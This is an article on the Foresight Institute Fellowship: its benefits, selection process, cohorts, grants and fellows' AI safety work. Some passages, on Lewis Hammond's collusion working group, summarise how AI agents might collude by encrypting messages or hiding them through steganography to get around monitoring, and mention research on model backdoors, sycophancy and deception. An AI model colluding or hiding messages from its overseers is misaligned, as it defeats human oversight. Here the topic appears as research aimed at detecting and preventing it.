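# The Foresight Institute Fellowship and its support for AI safety researchers

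## The Foresight Institute and what a fellow receives

The Foresight Fellowship is a one-year programme for early-career scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs. The Foresight Institute, the American non-profit that runs it, backs research it considers too ambitious or too interdisciplinary for established funders. Fellows work on nanotechnology, ageing, brain interfaces, space and artificial intelligence. Some of the AI fellows work on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The programme gives fellows access to people and events but very little money.

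Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, according to its *About* page. It first focused on nanotechnology, which at the time meant Drexler's proposal for machines that would build things with atomic precision. It held its first conference on the topic in 1989. The institute also took up computer security early, and it traces the term "open source" to one of the weekly security meetings at its office in Los Altos, California, in the late 1990s.

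Today the institute works through grants, prizes, fellowships and events. Its Feynman Prize for nanotechnology went to David Baker in 2004 and Fraser Stoddart in 2007, years before each won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Foresight cites both as evidence that it can spot talent early. Allison Duettmann, who joined in 2015, was president and chief executive until October 2026 and now sits on the board, according to the Foresight Institute's profile page, *Allison Duettmann*. Peterson, who previously led the institute, is now interim president. One programme manager, Lydia La Roux, runs both the events and the fellowship.

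### What the year includes

The current terms are those of Foresight Institute's *Foresight Fellowship*, the programme page as it stood in December 2026. A fellow gets:

- introductions to senior scientists, funders and other mentors
- attendance, with travel paid, at one technical workshop and one Vision Weekend, Foresight's flagship conference
- membership of an online seminar group, with the option of presenting there
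- priority access to the AI Nodes, Foresight's workspaces in San Francisco and Berlin for people working on AI for science and safety
- a chance to share career successes with Foresight's community
- a career-counselling call every quarter
- a place in the alumni community afterwards

Some of these benefits are vague. The AI Nodes offer office space, local computing power and project funding, but Foresight does not explain whether priority access helps a fellow get a desk, money or both, or what alumni membership brings. The publicity is clearer, because Foresight's newsletter carries regular updates from fellows. In a mid-2025 issue, Foresight reported that Akash Kulgod, whose start-up uses dogs' sense of smell and brain-computer interfaces to detect disease, had presented a poster at a large cancer conference. Foresight also reported there that SecureBio, where the fellow Jasper Götting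 works, had helped release a test on which leading AI models beat expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work.

Foresight also helps fellows with J-1 visas, which let foreign researchers spend time in the United States, though it mentions this only on its donation page, *Fund the science and technology of the future*. The page gives the example of Lisa Thiergart, a former fellow who now leads a task force on protecting AI infrastructure from hostile states. For a researcher from abroad, this help could easily be worth more than all the other benefits combined, but Foresight does not publish how many fellows have received it or who qualifies.

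Fellows owe Foresight no project, report or minimum number of hours. In its call for the 2023 intake, *Apply to Foresight's 2023 Fellowship Program*, Foresight assumed that fellows would "continue to work in their existing career". *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, a job listing for people who want to work on pressing global problems, describes the 2027 fellowship as remote.

The programme page lists no stipend, salary or research budget, though it does not explicitly rule one out. On its donation page, the Foresight Institute writes that it is "fundraising to be able to provide Fellows with project stipends" and that many fellows call early project funding their biggest bottleneck. This implies that the fellowship does not yet pay for projects. It therefore suits people who already have a salary, a doctoral place or a company. Someone who hopes to leave a job for AI safety research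 would have to find the money elsewhere.

Foresight also funds research through a separate grants programme, which is easy to confuse with the fellowship because the terms are similar. Grantees are people or teams who receive project funding, currently between $10,000 and $100,000. Being selected for the one-year fellowship does not come with a grant, though some people have been both fellows and grantees. The institute also uses the title "senior fellow" for established associates. Foresight Institute's *Foresight PitchDeck* (2023), a presentation for donors, gives this title to Peterson, the co-founder, alongside the members of the board.

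### Who can apply, and how Foresight chooses

Applications close on 31 July for the following year's cohort, as they did in both 2025 and 2026. Before the latest deadline, Foresight held a half-hour question session on Zoom, for which 119 people signed up. The session was open to early-career people in AI, longevity biotechnology, neurotechnology, nanotechnology or space, according to the invitation, Foresight Institute's *Foresight Fellowship Q&A*.

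The programme page has a slightly different set of five focus areas, each with the topics that Foresight most wants to support:

- Secure AI: computer security, automating alignment, and secure multi-agent systems
- Longevity biotechnology: automation of research and laboratories, reversible biostasis (pausing a body's processes and restarting them), and new models of healthcare
- Nanotechnology: molecular 3D printing, and software for simulating and modelling molecules
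- Neurotechnology: brain-computer interfaces, whole brain emulation (a computer model of a brain detailed enough to reproduce how it works), and AI that draws on neuroscience
- Existential Hope, Foresight's name for its work on good long-term futures: among other things existential security, worldbuilding and strategic foresight

This second list leaves out space, but that probably means little, because the page includes space among the fellows' fields and the invitation also mentions it.

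The wording of the first item matters more for AI safety researchers. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and "automating alignment" means using AI to do part of that research. "Secure multi-agent systems" covers settings where many AI systems interact with one another and with people. The list leaves out much of the work safety researchers do elsewhere, such as studying the inner workings of models or testing them for dangerous abilities. Applicants from those areas would have to connect their work to security or automation. People who think brain research can make AI safer could also apply under neurotechnology, and those who work on long-term strategy could apply under Existential Hope.

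Besides fit with a focus area, Foresight looks for four qualities in applicants. The first is domain expertise, which it expects them to show through publications, laboratory placements or notable projects. The second is technical excellence, meaning work that is feasible and could plausibly do a lot of good. The other two, an ambitious vision and a commitment to growth, are matters of temperament that seem hard for an outsider to check. The demand for a track record is the most informative of the four. It makes this "early-career" fellowship a poor fit for someone still looking for a way into AI safety.

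In mid-2025, the Foresight Institute said it selected fellows "to advance beneficial use and avoid misuse" of their technologies. The current page no longer includes that sentence, and none of the criteria mention misuse. The edit is weak evidence of a policy change, especially since the AI focus area is mostly about security, but no published criterion gives applicants credit specifically for reducing risk.

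Foresight reports a 6% acceptance rate but does not give the number of applications. It publishes little about how it selects fellows. It does not say on the programme page who reads the applications, how the readers weigh a strong record against a bold idea, whether there is an interview, or whether each focus area has its own quota.

### Mentors and career counselling

Mentorship begins with an introduction from Foresight, whose report to donors, *2023 Q1 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023), describes arranging one-to-one calls between fellows and mentors. The report doesn't specify a number of meetings or mention an assigned supervisor, so a good deal must depend on what the fellow asks for and how generous the mentor is.

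The mentors Foresight lists on its programme page include John Hallman of OpenAI and Andrew Trask of OpenMined, which develops software for learning from data without exposing it. Andrew Woo and Molly MacKinlay come from Protocol Labs, a company known for decentralised data storage. Others work at World, a digital-identity project, and at Normative, which makes carbon-accounting software. A fellow working on privacy, cryptography or decentralised computing will find obvious matches among them. Of these employers, only OpenAI trains frontier AI models, and a fellow working on the theory of alignment would probably rely more on introductions to people outside the list.

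The counselling calls are group events for fellows from all cohorts. An older index of the recordings, Foresight Institute's *Fellowship Mentorship Videos*, includes these speakers:

- Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype and a prominent funder of AI safety work, in Foresight Institute's *Foresight Mentorship with Jaan Tallinn* (2023)
- Tom Kalil, then chief innovation officer of the philanthropic venture Schmidt Futures, in Foresight Institute's *Tom Kalil*
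- Danielle Strachman, who invests in start-ups by dropouts and "sci-fi scientists" and helped to set up the Thiel Fellowship, in Foresight Institute's *Career Counseling with Danielle Strachman*
- Caleb Watney, co-head of a think tank on innovation policy, in Foresight Institute's *Caleb Watney, Institute for Progress*
- Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress, and Peterson

Later calls featured Seemay Chou, Anastasia Gamick, Cate Hall and Barbara Diehl. Diehl's session, Foresight Institute's *Barbara Diehl Career Counseling* (2025), dates from July 2025. Most of the speakers with a stated background fund, organise or argue for science, and few are working researchers, which suits a fellow thinking of founding something. Anyone can watch the recordings, so the fellowship adds a place on the live call.

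One example is the session with Sonia Arrison, a Foresight board member who invests in longevity companies. The Foresight Institute advertises it as guidance on careers in emerging technologies, including how AI and biotechnology affect the job market and how to find work that is both fulfilling and useful. The published description is mostly Arrison's story, though, and doesn't list recommendations. According to the Foresight Institute, Arrison moved from Canada to California in 1999 and explained the internet to members of Congress, then became interested in nanotechnology and later in longevity. Peter Thiel persuaded Arrison to turn some articles on longevity into a book. Arrison then made a first investment in a biotechnology project and, when the field began to look investable, chose to invest in it rather than write a second book. A fellow might draw the lesson that it helps to write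 in public about a neglected subject and move into it as it grows, but that is an inference from the career of one unusually well-connected person.

### Vision Weekends, workshops and seminar groups

A Vision Weekend brings all of Foresight's fields together for two or three days. The 2025 edition in the San Francisco Bay Area ran from 5 to 7 December with the theme "AI for X", according to Foresight Institute's *New AI Grantees, Important Deadlines, AI x Bio Talks*. Most of the recorded talks last between 9 and 17 minutes, and subjects that year ranged from brain mapping to lobbying for longevity research. In one talk, Hallman, the mentor from OpenAI, and Rico Meinl, a 2023 fellow, discussed faster progress in the life sciences. Foresight also planned office hours with experts, one-to-one meetings, technology demonstrations, sessions on topics chosen by participants, laboratory tours, a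 pitch contest for $10,000 and a cyberpunk party.

Ticket prices for 2025, from the newsletter, show roughly what this part of the fellowship is worth:

| Ticket | Early price | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| Main event | $400 | $600 |
| Main event and VIP gatherings | $750 | $1,500 |
| Main event, subsidised for junior researchers who apply | $200 | $250 |

Foresight does not specify which ticket fellows get. Sponsors who pay $10,000 or more can attend VIP events with "speakers, grantees and Fellows", which suggests that fellows attend the events covered by the most expensive pass. But many fellows could presumably have applied for the subsidised ticket, so they save closer to $200 than $1,500 on admission. For fellows who have to cross an ocean, the paid travel is probably worth more than the ticket.

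Foresight holds more than 40 online seminars a year, in which a researcher presents to a small group and joins the discussion. In 2023 donors could join one seminar group for $240 a year, which gives a rough price for access. Outsiders can also apply. Fellows who have presented include Nora Ammann, on building resilience for an age of advanced AI, and Dean Thomas, on machines that make machines. Foresight publishes many of the recordings, so a talk can reach people outside the group.

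Workshops are smaller than Vision Weekends and more closely tied to research. The neurotechnology workshop that Foresight planned for 11 and 12 October 2025 in San Francisco had places for 60 scientists, builders and funders. Workshops start with short talks by selected speakers. Participants then split into working groups to devise projects, which they present at the end to an audience that includes funders. The projects are eligible for Foresight grants, and other funders in the room may also consider them.

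About fifty people attended a 2023 workshop on cryptography, security and AI, where the speakers included Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on aligning superhuman AI. The Foresight Institute told its donors that the working groups proposed using cryptography to stop AI systems from colluding, to prevent hidden backdoors in machine-learning models and to make hardware more secure. A fellow working on one of those problems would have spent two days with possible collaborators and funders.

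The workshops have no public ticket price for comparison. Donors who give at least $10,000 a year get a workshop invitation, but the donation also buys other benefits and is mainly a gift, so it is a poor measure of what a seat is worth. Fellows occasionally win money at workshops. At a larger one in Berkeley in 2025, on AI and longevity research, 2023 fellow Logan Collins and two colleagues won a $10,000 grant to build an AI model that predicts a cell's state from its shape.

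## 2017 to 2023: from ten fellows to 76

Foresight announced its first ten fellows in March 2017. *2017 Foresight Fellows Announced in Molecular Machines, Space, Longevity, Artificial Intelligence* (Foresight Institute, 2017) lists six fellows in chemistry, protein engineering and molecular machines, one in space technology and one in longevity. Nell Watson, who worked on machine ethics, was the only AI fellow. The tenth, Michael Skuhersky, worked on mind uploading, the attempt to copy a mind into a computer.

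The Foresight Institute judged applicants on technical ability, originality, experience and how much they could change their field. It looked for technologies that were "relatively undervalued in the media", and argued that it had the most impact when it supported big research ideas early. It already knew at least one of the people it chose, Chuyang Cheng, who worked in the laboratory of Feynman Prize winner Fraser Stoddart and had won a student award from Foresight in 2015.

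Skuhersky was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab trying to emulate a simple brain. The emulation was supposed to respond to stimuli exactly as the real animal would, according to *Some humans we really want to tell you about*, a Foresight Institute newsletter from early 2018. Foresight later funded brain emulation partly for AI safety, but in 2017 it listed the work simply as mind uploading.

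### More AI fellows, and some missing years

AI became much more prominent in the second year. In *We're thrilled to open up applications for the 2018 Foresight Fellowship*, the institute especially welcomed people working on AI, artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can), cybersecurity and blockchains, as well as nanotechnology and longevity. It again chose ten fellows, five of whom had some form of AI in their fellowship title. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people could control a superintelligent system, was the fellow in "AI Safety & Security" and the first to have AI safety in the title. Another of the five, Ryan Carey, was also an AI safety researcher. The other three worked on corporate artificial general intelligence, AI with blockchains, and AI for life extension.

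Foresight published a page for each of the next two years' classes, but it is unclear how many fellows either class had. Two profiles from 2020 give some idea of the range of fellows' work. Foresight Institute's *Daniel Elton* describes a scientist at the US National Institutes of Health who applied AI to medical scans, studied how to make such systems robust and explainable, and maintained an interest in long-term AI safety. Foresight Institute's *Tessa Alexanian* describes a fellow in responsible biotechnology who organised biosecurity events around San Francisco.

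For 2021, Foresight sorted applicants into four tracks: molecular machines, health extension, Existential Hope and a computing track called "Intelligent Cooperation". The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach was a fellow that year. Others used AI for biology. Foresight lists Stephen Malina, who used machine learning to design viruses that carry gene therapies into cells, and JJ Ben-Joseph, who worked on biosecurity and AI. Ben-Joseph worked for the biosecurity arm of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US national security. A count of "AI fellows" would be a poor measure of work on AI safety, because it would include fellows like Malina, who used machine learning simply as a tool.

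The Foresight Institute had 40 fellows in 2022, twice as many as in 2021, according to its *2022 Progress Report & 2023 Plans* (2022). Its core staff grew from three to eight over the same period.

| Cohort | Fellows | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | Full list of names |
| 2018 | 10 | Full list of names |
| 2019 | Unclear | |
| 2020 | Unclear | |
| 2021 | About 20 | Half the 2022 figure |
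| 2022 | 40 | Foresight's annual report |
| 2023 | 76 | Foresight's presentation for donors |

The 2022 successes in the Foresight Institute's report include a paper in which Yip Fai Tse and the philosopher Peter Singer argued that AI ethics should cover animals because AI affects them too. They also include a million-dollar grant from the US National Science Foundation to Joshua Tan's Metagovernance Project to study how communities change the way they govern themselves. The report has news of Watson, from the 2017 class, as well, so it doesn't cover only what one cohort did in one year.

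### The 2023 cohort

By October 2022 Foresight had received more than 150 applications for the 2023 fellowship. If few more arrived after that, about half of the applicants got in, compared with the 6% that Foresight reports today. Foresight planned to add neurotechnology and space to the fellowship, help more fellows with visas, and give some fellows small grants. It is still raising money for fellows' projects. It also wanted fellows to take an oath to develop technology beneficially and reduce threats, though it is not clear that any cohort took one.

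The final number for 2023 depends on the document. In January, the Foresight Institute (2023) welcomed "60+" fellows and separately launched a Prodigy Fellowship for exceptionally talented young people. The November presentation for donors gives 76 fellows, while *Advancing Our Mission in 2024*, a Foresight fundraising appeal, gives 78. Late additions could explain the rise during the year, but Foresight doesn't account for the difference between 76 and 78. Either way, the cohort was nearly eight times as large as the first. Foresight had promised each of the 2017 fellows "personalized attention", which must be harder to give to a group that size.

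The Foresight Institute picked out fellows from each focus area for its donors, among them:

- **Longevity:** Rico Meinl, who used machine learning to model ageing, and Raiany Romanni, who tried to improve journalism about longevity
- **Neurotechnology:** Logan Collins, who worked on emulating insect brains, and Andy Matuschak, who designed tools for thinking
- **Intelligent Cooperation:** Lewis Hammond, who studied cooperation between AI systems, Ghada Almashaqbeh, who worked on encryption with polymers that nobody can clone, and Morgan Livingston, who worked on cyber and AI policy
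- **Space:** Tomas Gesino, who was developing a rail gun to launch payloads, and Nathan Johnson, who worked on space policy
- **Molecular machines:** Erik Benson, who made nanoscale machinery from DNA, and Xinru Wang, who designed proteins that bind to receptors

Two other fellows worked on questions about AI and society. Ross Gruetzemacher launched the website of the Transformative Futures Institute that year. Jamie Joyce of the Society Library ran weekly hackathons at the Internet Archive over the summer, where people used AI to map knowledge. Foresight Institute's *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023), a report to donors from that autumn, lists both among the year's success stories. Joyce had already spoken as a fellow in early 2022, so either some people stay for more than one year or Foresight sometimes counts former fellows. Adding up the cohorts could therefore count some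 people more than once.

The Foresight Institute told donors in 2023 that the fellowship was in its sixth year. Counting from 2017, it should have been the seventh, and the Foresight Institute (2018) had called 2018 the second year. The fellowship did not skip a year, since it had a class of fellows every year from 2017 to 2023. The institute may have counted full years since the launch, or made a mistake.

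### Intelligent Cooperation and multipolar scenarios

Most of the AI fellows of this period came under Intelligent Cooperation, the forerunner of today's Secure AI area. Foresight Institute's *Apply to the 2021 Foresight Fellowship* defined the track as work in computing, cryptography and AI "to help humans and emerging intelligences cooperate". The idea is to let people and AI systems make deals, share information and check on each other without needing much trust. Cryptography can keep data private or prove that a message is genuine. Computer security limits what a hostile program can do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps designers find rules under which cooperation is in everyone's interest.

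As a result, the group was mixed, and a fellow in this track could easily have had nothing to do with AI safety. The speakers at its first session of 2022, summarised in Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Launch 2022* (2022), included Rosie Campbell and David Manheim, both fellows who worked on AI policy and risk. But Mark Miller, a computer security researcher, talked about a legal system built on smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically. Others were interested in funding science through decentralised networks.

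The track fits Foresight's interest in multipolar scenarios, in which many AI systems and groups hold power. The alternative is that one system, or whoever controls it, gains a decisive advantage. If that system has bad goals, or its owners abuse it, nobody can correct the mistake. When many groups and systems hold power, the others can still resist, and people with different values don't have to agree on one set of goals for an all-powerful machine.

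In Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Workshop Introduction*, Allison Duettmann, then Foresight's chief executive, made a related case for bringing cryptography, security and AI safety researchers together. Duettmann argued that security experts already assume someone will try to break their systems, and that safety researchers need much the same mindset. Duettmann also described more practical opportunities: protecting AI companies from theft, attacking one's own models to find their weaknesses, stopping AI systems from colluding, and letting people cooperate without giving up their privacy.

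The main objection to aiming for a multipolar future is that more actors make coordination harder and create more ways to fail. If ten developers can build a dangerous system, everyone's safety depends on the most careless of the ten. Each also has a reason to cut corners, because the other nine might get ahead. A single careful developer would not have that problem, but the winner of a race might not be careful.

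On a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, Duettmann suggested a technical remedy in the form of an agreement "enforced multilaterally by this cryptographic monitoring fabric". The parties would watch one another without needing a world government to do it. Duettmann added that people who think only about the futures they want to avoid never build the ones they want.

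That second point is about motivation and doesn't answer the objection. The monitoring proposal partly does, because if it worked, developers would have less reason to fear that their rivals were secretly cheating. But the rivals would have to sign an agreement first, and monitoring would do little about a developer who refused. Monitoring could also fail if the AI systems helped each other get around it, a problem one of the 2023 fellows was studying.

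### The July 2023 workshop and Lewis Hammond

Lewis Hammond was a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford and, according to Foresight Institute's *Lewis Hammond*, the acting executive director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with people and each other. He therefore already had a leading position in a small field when he joined the fellowship.

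In *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, a talk for Foresight, Hammond pointed out that most AI safety research considers a single AI system. Cooperative AI aims to make systems better at finding outcomes that benefit all the people and machines involved. Even if someone solved alignment for one system, problems could still arise once millions of such systems started to bargain and compete.

Hammond took part in Foresight's second workshop on cryptography, security and AI, held in San Francisco on 10 and 11 July 2023. The first workshop, in 2022, had included talks on cryptographic tools, computational markets and ways to prove that an internet user is a real person. The 2023 programme had more about alignment. The Foresight Institute (2023) listed a talk by Jan Leike of OpenAI, a conversation on alignment with Kipply Chen of Anthropic, and a talk on the interpretability and security of AI models,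 meaning how to understand what happens inside them and how to protect them. Participants split into groups, produced seven project proposals and voted for the most promising. Besides those on collusion, backdoors and hardware, the Foresight Institute mentioned proposals for secure personal AI assistants, reliable identity systems and a way to "securely open-source alignment".

Hammond's talk was about "delegation games", in which people hand over tasks to AI systems that then have to deal with one another. Foresight Institute's *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, a summary of the talk, separates problems of control from problems of cooperation. Suppose two companies each use an AI agent to negotiate a contract. It is a failure of control if one agent pursues a different goal from its company's or negotiates badly. But even if both agents are capable and pursue their companies'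 goals, they might fail to reach a deal when almost any deal would have been better for both companies. Making each agent more obedient would not fix this failure of cooperation.

Hammond led a working group on collusion, which Foresight Institute's *Working Group 1* defines as cooperation between AI agents that harms humans. Two AI systems might collude by encrypting their messages or by using steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, such as an ordinary email. The group looked for ways to detect and prevent collusion. It discussed which features of a setting, such as private communication channels, make collusion easier. It also considered treating a whole market or game as one "super agent" made up of many smaller ones.

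This matters for the multipolar argument because many AI systems are safer than one only if they keep each other in check. If they can secretly coordinate, a world that seems to have many centres of power could behave as if it had one.

After the workshop, Hammond co-wrote *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (December 2023) with Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues. The paper proposes a general mathematical definition of collusion between learning agents. The definition applies to games that unfold over many steps, partly by chance, and in which each agent sees only part of the game. The paper also discusses how to change a game's rules to reduce collusion, with support from theory and experiments. It addresses the same problem the working group had taken up five months earlier, but that does not show that it grew out of the workshop.

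That autumn Hammond also spoke on a panel at Foresight's Vision Weekend in France. The panellists debated, among other topics, whether companies should release powerful AI openly (Foresight Institute, *Vision Weekend France*). By December Hammond was research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation. In the talk *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond (2023) presented "a big list of risks" at a meeting meant to focus on solutions. The foundation later published a report under the same title. It warned in *Updates in Cooperative AI* that the advantages of autonomous agents would drive people to adopt them, and that the risks from their interactions were "significant and under-appreciated".

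The Cooperative AI Foundation scheduled an online seminar for September 2026 on how to govern AI agents that interact with each other. The programme lists three speakers: Hammond and Marta Bieńkiewicz, both of the foundation, and Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution.

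## 2023 to 2026: more support for AI safety and neurotechnology

In August 2023, a month after the workshop where Lewis Hammond's group discussed collusion, Foresight launched its first grant programme. The money was for AI safety, in three areas that Foresight considered underexplored:

- neurotechnology, including whole brain emulation and "lo-fi" emulation, which copies a brain's behaviour with less biological detail
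- cryptography and computer security, to protect AI systems and the information around them
- safe multipolar scenarios, and games between many AI agents

Foresight already had fellows in all these fields. Now it could also pay for research in them.

By the autumn it had received more than 50 applications and approved two, according to the Foresight Institute. Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö received $52,682 for the first version of Aintelope, a framework of cooperating AI agents that models human emotions to study how values form. Keenan Pepper received $70,000 to build virtual worlds in which AI agents are part of the environment they reason about.

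Pepper's main goal was to reproduce a theoretical result about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. In the original paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the players are short programs, handwritten in formal logic, that can read each other's code. Each program cooperates when it can prove that the other will too. Pepper wanted to see the same behaviour in trained transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models.

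### The grants and the AI Nodes

In November 2023, the Foresight Institute (2023) told donors that it aimed to give out $1 million a year. It distributed $1.5 million in 2024, according to its *November 2024 Newsletter* (2024). By mid-2025 it was advertising $5 million a year in a call for proposals, though this may be a budget rather than what it spent. By June 2026 the figure had fallen to about $3 million a year, according to Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, and that sum also had to cover longevity and nanotechnology.

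By late 2024 Foresight had added a fourth area, automating research and forecasting. In mid-2025 it stopped taking general applications and asked for proposals on 39 specific topics.

The Foresight Institute announced five new grants in July 2025. Dawn Song of the University of California planned to test how well AI systems find and exploit flaws in real software. Adam Binksmith's AI Village lets the public watch AI agents pursue loosely defined goals over long periods, and he hoped to use it to reproduce known safety problems such as deception. Richard Mallah proposed a platform that detects when AI agents' decisions affect one another and settles the agents' disagreements. The agents' makers would have to trust the platform but not each other, which is close to the original idea of Intelligent Cooperation. The other two grants funded work on brain emulation and a project on how AI affects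 people's values.

Foresight announced the AI Nodes that November in *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*, arguing that computing power, talent and decisions were becoming too concentrated and that independent hubs could counter this. The Berlin Node held its first open house on 1 March 2026, according to Foresight. There is now also a partner Node in Cape Town, in collaboration with the Cape Institute for Safe AI.

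The Nodes also changed who can get a grant. Foresight now favours projects that use AI as their main tool, and it funds people who don't want to work at a Node only in exceptional cases. Foresight Institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* explains that anyone can apply for a free desk or free computing power without a grant. Fellows' priority access to the Nodes is probably more valuable than it looks, because a fellow who already works at one meets a condition that most outside applicants would have to move to meet. Priority access is of little use to a fellow with a laboratory job in another city.

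The latest call for proposals, which closed on 31 October 2026, had three parts: computing hardware that individuals or communities own, better coordination and accountability, and AI-driven science. Computer security, the first focus area in June, no longer had its own heading. Typical grants were $30,000 to $100,000, and grantees had to make their code, data and results public, according to Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*.

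### More applicants and smaller cohorts

The fellowship became much harder to get into over the same period. Foresight received more than 150 applications for 2023 and three times as many, probably at least 450, for 2024. The cohort shrank from 76 to 43, so by this estimate fewer than one in ten applicants got in for 2024, compared with about half the year before.

Foresight now supports seven fellows a year in AI safety and related fields, according to its *Secure AI* page. If cohorts are still about as large as in 2024, that is about one fellow in six. The seven are hard to identify because the page lists names without cohort years. It listed six names in May 2026, and by August only one of them, Maxx Yung, was still there.

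### What the Secure AI fellows work on

Vivek Nair, one of those named in August, works on the security of AI agents. Nair runs Multifactor, a start-up that builds tools to check who an agent is acting for, limit what it may do and record what it did, according to Foresight Institute's *Vivek Nair*. If someone gives an agent their password so it can book a flight, it can do anything they can do. With a narrower permission, it could buy one ticket but not change the account settings, and the owner could check afterwards what it had bought. This limits the damage from an agent with bad goals or bad judgement, though the agent could still misuse the permissions it has.

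Nair previously worked on privacy in virtual reality. Nair and colleagues at Berkeley showed that a machine-learning program could pick out one user among 55,000 from 100 seconds of movement data, as the Hertz Foundation reported in *Keeping Virtual Reality Safe and Secure* (2023).

Dmitrii Usynin was a 2024 fellow, one of the few whose cohort is clear (Foresight Institute, *2024 Fellow Dmitrii Usynin*). He was a doctoral student at Imperial College London and the Technical University of Munich, and studied how to attack and defend AI systems that several parties train together. Hospitals, for example, might want to train a model on all their scans without sharing them. In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. But those changes can still reveal information about patients, and a dishonest participant can use them to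 corrupt the model.

Differential privacy addresses the first problem by adding random noise to training, so that including or leaving out any one patient hardly changes the result. Formally, the probability of any outcome can change by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy and usually a less accurate model. In *Meaningfully Evaluating Large-scale Machine Learning Under Privacy Constraints*, Usynin added that data owners need a reason to take part, and discussed rewarding them for useful data. The link to AI safety is fairly loose, but methods for catching a participant who tampers with a shared medical model could also protect other AI systems.

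Gavin Leech's work is closer to what most people in the field would call alignment. Leech co-founded Arb Research, a research and forecasting consultancy, according to Foresight Institute's *Gavin Leech*. In 2023 Leech and five others, including the former fellow Lisa Thiergart, developed activation addition, a way to steer a language model without retraining it. The researchers run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and record the numbers inside the network for each. They subtract the "hate" numbers from the "love" numbers and add the difference back in while the model writes something else, which pushes the text towards love. Leech put 190 hours into the project and described the method as the first alignment method that needs no training data. It can control the tone or topic of a text, but that is far short of controlling what a capable system is trying to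 achieve.

Leech also publishes a yearly review of AI safety research, according to Leech's *Academic CV*. The review may be as useful to a newcomer or a funder as another paper.

Nora Ammann has the largest budget of the group. Ammann co-founded PIBBSS, which supports research that draws on intelligent behaviour in nature to help make AI safe, according to Foresight Institute's *Nora Ammann*. In 2024 Ammann left PIBBSS's leadership to join the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a move Ammann announced in *New Executive Team and Board PIBBSS*. Ammann now runs the agency's Safeguarded AI programme, which has about £60 million, according to MATS's *Nora Ammann (ARIA)*.

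The programme is building mathematical tools that let AI agents deliver software together with a proof that it meets a specification. People could then use the work of an AI system they don't trust, because a simple program can check the proof. Someone still has to write the specification, and the proof doesn't protect against dangers the specification leaves out. Foresight does not give Ammann's cohort year, so it is unclear whether the fellowship came before or after any of these jobs.

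### Tianyi Alex Qiu and value lock-in

Tianyi Alex Qiu received both a grant and a fellowship from Foresight. The grant, announced in July 2025, went to Qiu, then at Peking University, and Zhonghao He of the University of Cambridge for work on value lock-in. In value lock-in, a society's current moral mistakes become permanent because something stops it from correcting them. For example, people in many past societies accepted slavery. If powerful AI had fixed those societies' values in place, later generations might never have rejected slavery.

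AI could do this without anyone planning it. Language models learn from what people have written, and people ask the models for advice and write down what they learn. The next models train partly on that writing. Each round can make common opinions more common and rare ones rarer, including those that later generations would have recognised as right. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, adds to the problem. A user who brings a half-formed opinion to a sycophantic assistant gets the same opinion back, better argued, and has less reason to question it.

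According to Foresight, He and Qiu had already published empirical evidence that AI drives lock-in, and their study was under review at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They had also designed what Foresight called a "simple, principled algorithmic intervention" to make language models less sycophantic and reduce lock-in. The grant was for building and testing this intervention. Foresight's announcement doesn't include numbers from the study or a technical description of the intervention.

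A good test would be difficult to design. Measuring whether a model agrees with its users less often is fairly easy, but a model that contradicts everyone would pass. The test should measure whether people who use the model become better at changing their minds when they meet a good argument, and that takes longer to find out. Deciding how hard the model should push is also awkward, because if it moves millions of users away from their current beliefs in the same direction, it might lock in a different set of values. A remedy that encourages people to look at more evidence, without favouring a conclusion, would avoid most of these problems.

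By August 2026 Foresight listed Qiu as a Secure AI fellow. Qiu was not among the names displayed in May, which suggests that the fellowship came after the grant, though Foresight does not give the year. That order would make sense, because Foresight can see how a grantee works over several months before offering a fellowship, which provides contacts and a place to present the results.

Thiergart, Ammann and the chemist Dean Thomas have also been fellows and are on Foresight's list of past grantees. But Foresight was rarely their only backer, and Qiu also gained recognition elsewhere. Research that Qiu led won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, and Qiu has been a fellow in Anthropic's AI safety programme, according to Foresight Institute's *Tianyi Alex Qiu*.

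### Why Foresight counts neurotechnology as AI safety

Neurotechnology has been part of the AI safety grants from the start, which is unusual. Foresight gives two main reasons. One is that brain-computer interfaces could help people keep up with AI. A person supervising an AI system can only read, think and type so fast. With a faster connection, people might follow the system's work more closely, or do some jobs themselves that they would otherwise have to hand over. In 2025 Foresight wrote of tools to "better collaborate with, or compete against, AI systems".

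The connection is probably not the main bottleneck. Someone who can't follow a complicated plan on a screen may not be able to follow it through an implant either. The argument is stronger for interfaces that improve memory or attention than for those that only move information faster, but the first kind is harder to build.

The other reason is that brains could be a model for safer AI. Developers train today's systems on huge datasets and can't be sure what goals those systems will end up with. An emulation of a human brain would start with human motives, which people have long experience with. In late 2024 Foresight described emulations as "interpretable alternatives to AGI", meaning that researchers could understand how they work. A lo-fi emulation would be an ordinary AI model trained on recordings of brain activity and behaviour, in the hope that it comes to think more like a person.

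Neither version is safe by default. Researchers could inspect every simulated neuron in an emulation and might still struggle to explain what it does, as they do with language models, even though they can inspect every number in them. An emulation could have human motives such as cruelty and ambition, and it might run faster than a person and copy itself. A lo-fi model could behave like a human in situations similar to its training data but quite differently in others.

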